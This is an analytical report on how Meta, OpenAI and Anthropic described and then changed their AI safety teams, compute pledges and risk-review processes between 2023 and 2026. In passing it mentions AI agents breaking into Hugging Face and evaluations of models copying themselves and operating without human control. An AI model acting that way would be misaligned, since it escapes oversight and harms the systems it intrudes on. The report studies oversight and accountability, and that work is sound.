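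No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data and sharing the results of its own audits. None met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. The companies also did poorly on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the researchers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely.

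Because the wording is loose, a company with two safety researchers could pass on the same terms as one with two hundred. The published discussion of the scores doesn't cover the size of any safety team, and readers can't use the ranking to work out which company had the most safety staff.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of how well the companies did. The practices were voluntary, and the UK government wrote that some might turn out to be unworkable or undesirable. Anthropic sent its answers three weeks before the paper came out, so it may not have seen the list before answering. Some of the scoring is debatable too. The researchers took points from Amazon partly because it didn't mention model cards. But Amazon had described its "AI Service Cards", which similarly explain the uses and limits of its AI services, although the one for Titan wasn't ready.

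Anthropic did best on capability scaling, largely because it was the only company that had published a policy. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) later compared that policy with the government's guidance. One of its top recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also wrote a critique, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. He and a collaborator left Inflection out because it was a late addition. A reader commented that Inflection said "the right things about red teaming and security" but didn't seem to grapple with the risks of its own plan to give everyone an AI companion for years or even decades. Inflection had a partial response to those risks, since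 it had worked with mental health professionals on sensitive conversations and was hiring researchers to study the psychology. Whether that was enough would depend partly on how many people it hired, a number the policy doesn't include.

The government presented the exercise as a start rather than a full check. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called it the start of the conversation. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called greater openness "a first step towards providing assurance". *On the UK Summit*, a blog post written after the event, makes the best case for the exercise. It argues that once the largest laboratories had published their answers, outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly, and could press the laboratories to improve or ask the government to step in.

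The Leverhulme ranking supports this argument, since it was possible only because the companies had answered the same questions at the same time. It also shows the limits of relying on companies to volunteer information. Microsoft had published a staff count but left it out, and Amazon gave the number of its PhD fellowships but not of its safety staff. If the request had also asked for staff numbers, both omissions would have been much harder to overlook.

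## Meta's submission and the break-up of its Responsible AI team

On 27 October 2023 the UK government published Meta's safety policy, in which the company said it was continuing to invest in its Responsible AI team. On 18 November Meta confirmed that it was breaking up the team. The statement was narrowly true when it was published, but it was a poor guide to the team's prospects. In 2025 Meta began to automate most of the risk reviews its products go through before launch, and then cut some of the staff who worked on the reviews.

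### What the submission said about staff

The AGORA archive dates the document to 20 October, a week before the government published it. Meta described its two teams in a single sentence, saying that Fundamental AI Research, its research laboratory, had spent ten years working on safer AI systems and that the Responsible AI team worked on issues such as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Neither description mentions severe risks from frontier models, which were the subject of the summit.

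Most of the detail about testing concerns Llama 2, a language model Meta had released for download. Employees, contract workers and outside firms red-teamed it on subjects ranging from human trafficking to unqualified financial advice. Meta also tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had dealt with them. It didn't say which team ran these tests, how many of the testers were its employees, or who could have delayed the release.

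The more than 2,500 testers mentioned in Meta's submission were hackers at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. They didn't work for Meta, and they tested models from at least six organisations.

The review Meta describes most clearly in its submission is for privacy. Meta put every dataset used to train Llama 2 through its standard privacy review, and it excluded its own users' data and some websites with a lot of information about private individuals. It described no equivalent review that the finished model had to pass for other risks.

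Meta said human reviewers would check users' reports of harmful answers in its own apps. Under the heading on monitoring misuse after release, it wrote only "See response above". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues linked Meta's low marks in this area to its policy of releasing models openly. A developer sees much less of what people do with a model once they can run it on their own computers, however many reviewers the developer employs.

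### The team's history and dispersal

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped design Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of the Responsible AI team in 2018, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. His task was to reduce the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. He left in 2021.

Meta had a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people who looked for ethical problems in its products. Meta disbanded that team in September 2022, while it was cutting costs (Fortune, 2022).

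The Responsible AI team outlasted it but shrank in a restructuring and had to compete for resources, according to a Business Insider report that the financial news site Benzinga summarised in October 2023. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's former head of AI, said the team had begun to focus more on compliance in 2022. He thought the change was reasonable, though not everyone at Meta liked it.

The team had released over 20 "system cards", which explain how AI chooses what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Some insiders thought the release had taken too long. In its submission, Meta mentioned its 22 existing system cards, presumably the same ones, but didn't credit the team.

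The Information, a technology news site, first reported the break-up, and Reuters (2023) published Meta's confirmation on 18 November. Most members would move to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta wanted them closer to the development of core products. Microsoft had made a similar argument earlier that year. Those joining generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI.

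Meta's statement doesn't give the team's size, so it is unclear how many people moved. It also doesn't show how much of their time they would still spend on responsible AI.

The submission was not plainly false, since the team existed on 27 October and a company that pays a team's salaries can say it is investing in it. But most readers would take "continue to invest" to mean stable or growing support, and the team had already shrunk. If managers had also decided on the break-up by 20 October, the sentence was misleading from the start. No public evidence shows when they decided, but a reorganisation can take weeks to plan, so some people at Meta may well have known about it by then, though not necessarily those who wrote to the government.

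The sentence quickly went out of date, but it was still in the document when AGORA copied it in September 2024, ten months after the break-up. The government had asked for a policy once and had not required updates, so Meta broke no rule by leaving the sentence in.

It is harder to tell whether the break-up made Meta's models less safe. The submission doesn't say that the team tested Llama 2 for dangerous abilities. After the break-up, the team's members could probably influence products earlier but had less independence, like Microsoft's champions.

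### The plan to automate risk reviews

Meta has published much better staffing figures for privacy than for responsible AI. Its *Privacy Progress Update* for 2024 reported that over 3,000 people "focus primarily on privacy", which is close to a full-time definition. In January 2025, Meta (2025) gave the same number for employees who "support" its privacy programme, a looser description that could include people with another main job.

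The company was then reviewing an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute could go as high as the chief executive.

Early in 2025, The Information reported on an internal post that gave privacy teams less authority to delay launches and product teams the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable. Executives had complained that privacy reviews slowed them down. A headcount wouldn't reflect this change, since all 3,000 people could have kept their jobs.

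On 31 May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents, obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, that showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

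Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, people would review a project if the product team wanted more advice or decided that the project involved new risks. At 1,400 reviews a month, 90% automation would leave about 140 for people. The actual drop in human reviews may have been smaller, because Meta had already automated part of the process and 90% was an upper limit.

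Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. According to CPO Magazine, the Meta executive Rob Sherman said in June 2025 that the tool did not make risk decisions. He may have meant that people write the rules and the tool only applies them, though this makes little difference to a product team that receives an instant answer and launches.

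The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. This makes the label "low-risk" less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that Meta's reply was untrue. Some changes in a sensitive area can be minor, and a company may drop a plan it has considered.

The defence depends even more on who recognises that a case is novel. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable, saying that people can only do so much in a given time, so a company that wants both speed and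 quality will need more AI, with humans checking it.

The documents are strong evidence of what Meta planned, but in May 2025 the evidence that it had carried out the plan was weaker. One current employee said the roll-out had been speeding up through April and May. The change also applied differently in the European Union, where Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data.

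### The job cuts of October 2025

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company had not said how many. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a blog post based on press reports, put the total at more than 100.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts in a memo that Business Insider obtained. He wrote that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made the results more accurate and reliable, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did".

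The cuts affected product risk programme managers, shared services and a privacy group that Meta was merging into a new compliance office, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. CPO Magazine wrote that the cuts also affected AI safety staff. That is possible, but the teams named in the other accounts mostly handled compliance.

If all 100 came from the 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, Meta cut about 3% of them. This probably understates the effect on reviews, because the 3,000 would include engineers who build privacy technology and others who never assessed a product. Radical Compliance had no figure for total compliance staff. If only a few hundred people carried out reviews, losing 100 would be a serious reduction.

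In May, Meta had defended itself by saying that automation would let people concentrate on difficult cases. According to the memo, by October it was also employing fewer people to handle them. The cuts are consistent with Meta's defence if routine work had taken up most of the staff's time, and Radical Compliance thought it plausible that Meta had become more efficient after years of hasty hiring.

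The cuts seem to have fallen on teams that help Meta comply with its 2019 settlement with the FTC, under which it paid $5 billion and accepted independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. Its privacy reviews therefore get a regular outside check that its Responsible AI team never had. But a privacy auditor might not notice if the reviewers became worse at spotting a dangerous chatbot.

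### What Meta now says about human review

By March 2026 Meta was publicly promoting the system that NPR had described. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI did a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and focused on the most novel and high-impact problems. The goal was for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He argued that AI could find problems while engineers were still writing the code and apply the same standards to every product.

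Protti didn't make clear whether an expert checks every case or only a sample. A sample seems more likely, because in 2025 Meta mentioned auditing decisions on projects that people hadn't assessed.

Meta's next privacy report, Meta's *Privacy progress update* for 2025, also differs from the one before it.

| | Report for 2024 | Report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People working mainly on privacy | Over 3,000 | No number |
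| Average reviews per month | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| What the reviews cover | Privacy | Privacy and other risks |
| Who assesses a project | Privacy experts from several departments | Product teams apply standard requirements; senior experts handle critical decisions on new kinds of product |
| Disputes | Can go up to the chief executive | Not mentioned in the section on reviews |

The number of reviews rose by 29%, but the later figure covers a broader process, so Meta may not have reviewed more products for privacy. In both reports, Meta mentions "thousands of people" in different roles across the company, who were working on privacy in the first report and on privacy, safety, security and other risks in the second. Meta gave no reason for dropping the more precise figure of 3,000.

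The report for 2025 supports Meta's claim that people handle novel cases. It gives certain AI products as an example of what goes to senior experts, whose decisions then become standard requirements for later products. This saves work, but the share of cases needing an expert should also fall over time. That is sensible when the later products really are similar, but riskier when a familiar feature starts running on a much more capable model, because the questionnaire may not show why the old requirement is no longer enough.

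Meta is more specific about people in its safety framework for frontier models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version on 8 April 2026. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level before safeguards. In one passage, either of them can approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, which would give the final say to the executive presumably also in charge of building the models.

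The Chief AI Officer must also make sure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. This promise is firmer than the one in the 2023 submission because it makes a particular executive responsible, but Meta doesn't say how many people would be enough.

The human decisions in the framework apply only to catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For other launches, Meta refers to a "mandatory risk review process" without specifying whether a person or an AI system does the reviewing. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), published that August, summarises the previous framework in its section on AI. It lists a decision on release as the last step, but also doesn't identify who makes it.

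The automation plan and the framework mostly cover different decisions, so they don't contradict each other. A new frontier model needs approval from a senior executive. A change to how an existing chatbot talks to teenagers would probably go through the ordinary risk review instead. Under the process described in 2025, the team that made the change could decide whether it needed human review.

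## OpenAI's statements to the UK and US governments about safety teams and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It repeated the promise to the UK government that October and to five US senators in the summer of 2024. By then it had closed the team that was supposed to lead the research, and it told the senators that the promise covered safety work across the whole company.

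Computing power limits what safety staff can do. Researchers usually have to train or run large models to test a new method, so a team with plenty of people but too few chips gets little done.

### The wording of the promise

The promise comes from *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of a new research team. OpenAI used "superalignment" for the problem of getting superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person, to do what people intend. Its methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, and it expected those methods to fail once people could no longer follow what the model was doing. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large scale. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

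OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Compute" means computing power, and "secured to date" limits the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. OpenAI didn't publish the total or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

The timing is even less clear. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team itself never found out how the 20% would be divided over the four years. One of his sources said it could have been 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the rest in the fourth.

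Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its total every year after that. The table shows how much safety research would get under three interpretations, with its share of the company's total in brackets.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years | A fifth of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
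| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 80 (20%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 160 (20%) |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 (20%) |

Someone who remembers the promise as "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 160 units in the fourth year. OpenAI could provide 20 units, or even five, and still argue that it had kept the promise.

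The yearly doubling is an assumption, but OpenAI has expanded fast. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Faster growth in total computing power makes the share for safety fall faster. Still, a fifth of a leading laboratory's 2023 computing power would have been an unusually large amount for safety research at the time.

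The original wording was clearer about what the computing power was for. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse and bias. On that wording, any team's experiments on controlling superintelligence would count towards the 20%, but work on stopping ChatGPT from giving racist answers would not.

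### What OpenAI told the UK government

In its summit submission, OpenAI wrote that it planned to give "this effort" a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. The explicit cut-off date was an improvement, but OpenAI had changed "are dedicating" to "plan to dedicate". It also now gave four years as the deadline for solving the problem, not as a time frame for the computing power.

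The phrase "this effort" came directly after a description of the Superalignment team and its leaders, and OpenAI left out its earlier remark that many teams would contribute. A UK official would therefore have had good reason to think that most of the computing power was going to Sutskever and Leike's team.

The other new team in the submission was Preparedness, which OpenAI announced publicly as part of its contribution to the summit. Its job was to track severe risks from frontier models, including cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological weapons, and the risk that models could copy themselves and operate without human control. OpenAI told the UK government that it was still setting the team up, but didn't give its current or planned size.

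*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum on 6 December, describes Mądry's team as driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the team had four people, including Mądry. He was hiring and expected the team to grow to 15 to 20 people, about the size of the safety and Superalignment teams.

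If those two teams had 15 to 20 people each, the three teams together had roughly 34 to 44 people in December 2023. This total may leave out people elsewhere in OpenAI, but the company could have given the UK government a figure of this kind two months earlier.

The four-person team was small for the work OpenAI gave it. The Preparedness Framework (Beta), the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, made the team responsible for writing reports on the latest evidence of risk, running safety drills, and working with another team on outside audits. The team could call on colleagues in security, policy research, Safety Systems and Superalignment to suggest safeguards. Its headcount therefore understated how many people would contribute, but the team also depended on staff it didn't manage.

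The framework also created a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, to advise OpenAI's leaders and board on their decisions. In the summit submission, the only body with a stated power to approve a release was the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

### The closure of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, less than seven months after the company named them in its submission. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

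According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team may have grown since December, when Axios implied that it had 15 to 20 people, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same staff. Someone tracking only the team's headcount would have seen no sign of trouble before its leaders resigned.

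Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its allocations every quarter, and researchers could apply for extra capacity between reviews. The Superalignment team applied repeatedly, and managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

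The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman then returned to his job. The team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team began. Both accounts could be right, since an existing shortage could have got worse.

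The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name. The sources also had a reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this term, that the company had never used it, and that it would change the paperwork.

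Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker in April 2026, reported that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew doesn't make clear whether this was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 or of a larger, later total. If the total had doubled by then, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount.

Even so, it is hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise by May 2024, because it could have given the team 1% or 2% in the first year while always intending to provide most of the computing power in the fourth. But nobody has published such a plan, and it would be an odd one for a team with a four-year deadline. OpenAI had also written in July 2023 that it was already dedicating the computing power. The reporting is good evidence that the announcement gave a false impression of how much the team would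 get.

After OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it could keep its promise only by providing computing power to other teams, so it mattered a great deal which kinds of work counted.

OpenAI defended the closure much as Microsoft and Meta had defended theirs, saying it was spreading the team's work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted a reply to Leike from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They wrote that they didn't yet know when new models would meet their safety bar and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They also wanted to focus on testing models under development, which is different work from preparing for superintelligence.

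A few days after the closure, OpenAI wrote in a statement for the AI summit in Seoul that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment in this work would only increase. The company gave the senators a similar answer two months later.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, an article for The Information, suggested that moving the researchers into the main research division might be better than keeping them apart, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. One drawback is that researchers without their own team have no dedicated budget to defend.

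### How many long-term safety staff left

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 were left. On those numbers, roughly 14 people, or 47%, had left within months. Kokotajlo didn't think they had acted together, and described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

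Kokotajlo had left in April, so his August count must have depended partly on information from others. He still had friends doing safety work at OpenAI. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, so outsiders could confirm a good part of the estimate.

Kokotajlo's figures don't quite match Kahn's. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team in May and that at least eight safety researchers, including the team's two leaders, had already left OpenAI. That makes about 33, slightly more than Kokotajlo's starting total for the whole company. Both men gave approximate numbers, and they may have differed on whom to count. The mismatch is too small to cast doubt on Kokotajlo's main point.

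His estimate covers only one kind of safety work. Other employees worked on the safety of existing models, and he said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could continue similar projects. He also counted how many of an original group remained, excluding new recruits. OpenAI could therefore have lost 14 of these specialists and still employed more safety staff in total than a year earlier.

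OpenAI didn't answer Goldman at first, but a day later a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on building capable and safe AI, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson didn't dispute Kokotajlo's estimate or offer another one. OpenAI had the exact figures and Kokotajlo did not, but because the company didn't provide them, his estimate is still the best available for that period.

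OpenAI had told the UK government that work on the risk of AI threatening humanity was a priority, and the departures are a fair test of that statement, however much the losses themselves mattered. Some prominent researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought fears of that risk were overblown, so they would presumably not have worried about a smaller team.

### The answer to the senators

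Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

The senators had misremembered or simplified OpenAI's promise. OpenAI had committed a share of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but the senators asked about a share of all its computing power. In the second year of the invented example above, the senators' version would require 40 units, while the original would require no more than 20.

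Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that the company had promised to devote at least a fifth of the computing power it had secured to AI safety over "a multi-year period", and that it was continuing to uphold this commitment. He added that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. In his answer to this question, he gave no figure for how much computing power safety research had received so far.

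NDTV reported that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing resources in the reply, but didn't mention that this meant 20% of what the company had secured by 2023. Altman also left out this limit in a post on X the next day, writing that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, "as we said last july".

| | Share | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
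|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | What OpenAI had secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| Summit submission, October 2023 | 20% | What it had secured by June 2023 | "This effort", after a description of the Superalignment team | No period for the computing power |
| Reply to senators, July 2024 | At least 20% | What it had secured | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |
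| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved the computing power for one team. In July 2023 it had said that many teams would contribute. But he replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", and the word "always" is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. In the announcement, OpenAI had treated the safety of current products as separate, existing work. In the summit submission, it had linked the computing power only to the Superalignment team's effort.

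Suppose that in one year OpenAI used four units of computing power for research on superintelligence and 16 for testing and filtering the products it was already selling. It would have used 20 units for safety as Kwon described it, but four for the purpose it announced in 2023. OpenAI may already have been using 20 units for product safety before it made the promise, in which case keeping the promise as Kwon described it would require nothing new.

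OpenAI changed the definition while presenting it as unchanged. It also replaced the four-year period with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. The original period ends in July 2027, four years after the announcement, and anyone with access to the accounts could then check whether OpenAI had kept its original promise.

The senators had also asked about the agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising the company. Kwon pledged not to enforce them, except where the company and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other. That should have made it easier for people who left later to describe their teams' work.

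### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described his resignation as the latest in a series of exits. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI broke up Brundage's team, which had worked on the company's and the world's readiness for more capable AI, and moved its work into other departments.

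Brundage's departure is weaker evidence of a dispute than Leike's. In explaining why he left, Brundage wrote that he had done much of what he had set out to do and had already told executives and the board where he saw gaps. He didn't single out OpenAI for cutting corners.

OpenAI hadn't mentioned its AGI Readiness team to the UK government, so closing the team didn't contradict the summit submission. The closure also doesn't disprove the company's statement in Seoul, five months earlier, that its investment in safety would only increase. However, OpenAI gave no staff or spending total with that statement for outsiders to check.

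OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and closed it in early 2026. The team mostly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and didn't work on controlling models. Someone counting safety teams by name would probably include it, but might leave it out if they counted by the work staff did.

OpenAI's Preparedness team has continued since its first two leaders left the role. Mądry moved to other work in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had once led Meta's Responsible AI team, gave up the role in 2025. Obsolete called his exit abrupt. Neither change made OpenAI's description of the team to the UK government false, because the description didn't name a leader.

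OpenAI's later documents are more about procedures than people. In its update on voluntary commitments for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described "significant investments" in cybersecurity and in protecting unreleased model weights from insiders, but gave no figures. It is unclear whether computing power used for security would count towards the 20%.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match new rules in California and the European Union. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. This may well be accurate, but a company can keep the same framework while the team behind it doubles or halves in size.

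Press accounts from that spring are harsher. Tech Brew, again drawing on the New Yorker, wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could destroy humanity, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have meant only that OpenAI doesn't use the term. But less than three years earlier, the company had told the UK government about a team for controlling superintelligence, and its original announcement had listed human extinction among the dangers.

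### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The newspaper later named them: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a round-up of the coverage, quotes OpenAI's first statement. The company said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and that this broke the trust its work depended on.

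The fired researchers denied misconduct in an open letter a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they sent it to the groups that OpenAI had set up to oversee safety: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group created under the Preparedness Framework in 2023, and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the way the company had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

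ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

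OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't describe the information or the violations.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited how they handled information as the reason. Korbak's account of his job doesn't rule out a violation, because someone whose work is to brief an outside investigator can still share something without permission. Balesni could still be right about the motive even if there was a violation, since a company may enforce a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

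Three people would barely change a count of OpenAI's safety staff. The dispute is about their mandate, particularly how freely safety researchers may talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI has long used such evaluators to reassure governments. In its summit submission, it described how the Alignment Research Center, which METR was originally part of, had tested GPT-4 before release to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

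### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same week after three and a half years at the company. In these reports, OpenAI tells outsiders how it tested a product and what it found. Robinson had led them for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October.

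Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour people expect of a nuclear plant. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

Robinson's main objection was to a method that OpenAI had recommended to the US Senate. In his December 2023 statement, Mądry credited "iterative deployment", which means releasing products in stages and learning from what goes wrong, with much of what the company understood. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's view that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

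OpenAI could reply that staged releases reveal problems no laboratory test would find. It made a similar argument to the UK government in 2023, writing that it couldn't predict every way people would use or abuse its technology. The argument works best when failures are small enough to recover from, and Robinson argued that this is no longer always the case.

He also described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI has hired so quickly that someone can reach that position in three and a half years because so many people arrived later, so the description doesn't necessarily mean that most of his early colleagues had quit. It does suggest that few of the staff now writing and checking OpenAI's safety reports were there when the company made its promises in 2023.

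Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared for its launches, though he saw less of the teams he didn't work with. The published extracts from his essay don't suggest that the 12 reports were inaccurate. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint was that the company's culture was broken and its staff were working too fast to be careful, not that a rule was missing, so the response doesn't really answer him.

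## Anthropic's description of its safety roles, from 2023 to its 2026 securities filing

Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, but its main public documents describe rules and a few senior posts rather than the size of its safety staff. Those posts got much of their authority from the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strongest rule, which committed it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

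### The promise to pause

Anthropic made that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, on 19 September 2023, 16 days before it sent its answers to the UK government. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) limited the commitment to catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into levels, loosely based on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much help to a terrorist.

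Each level required its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it needed thorough red-teaming that found no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause training or delay the release.

Some tests left little room for argument. For example, a model reached level 3 if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. But a model also reached level 3 if it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Experts could easily disagree about that, so it mattered who made the decision.

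### The Responsible Scaling Officer

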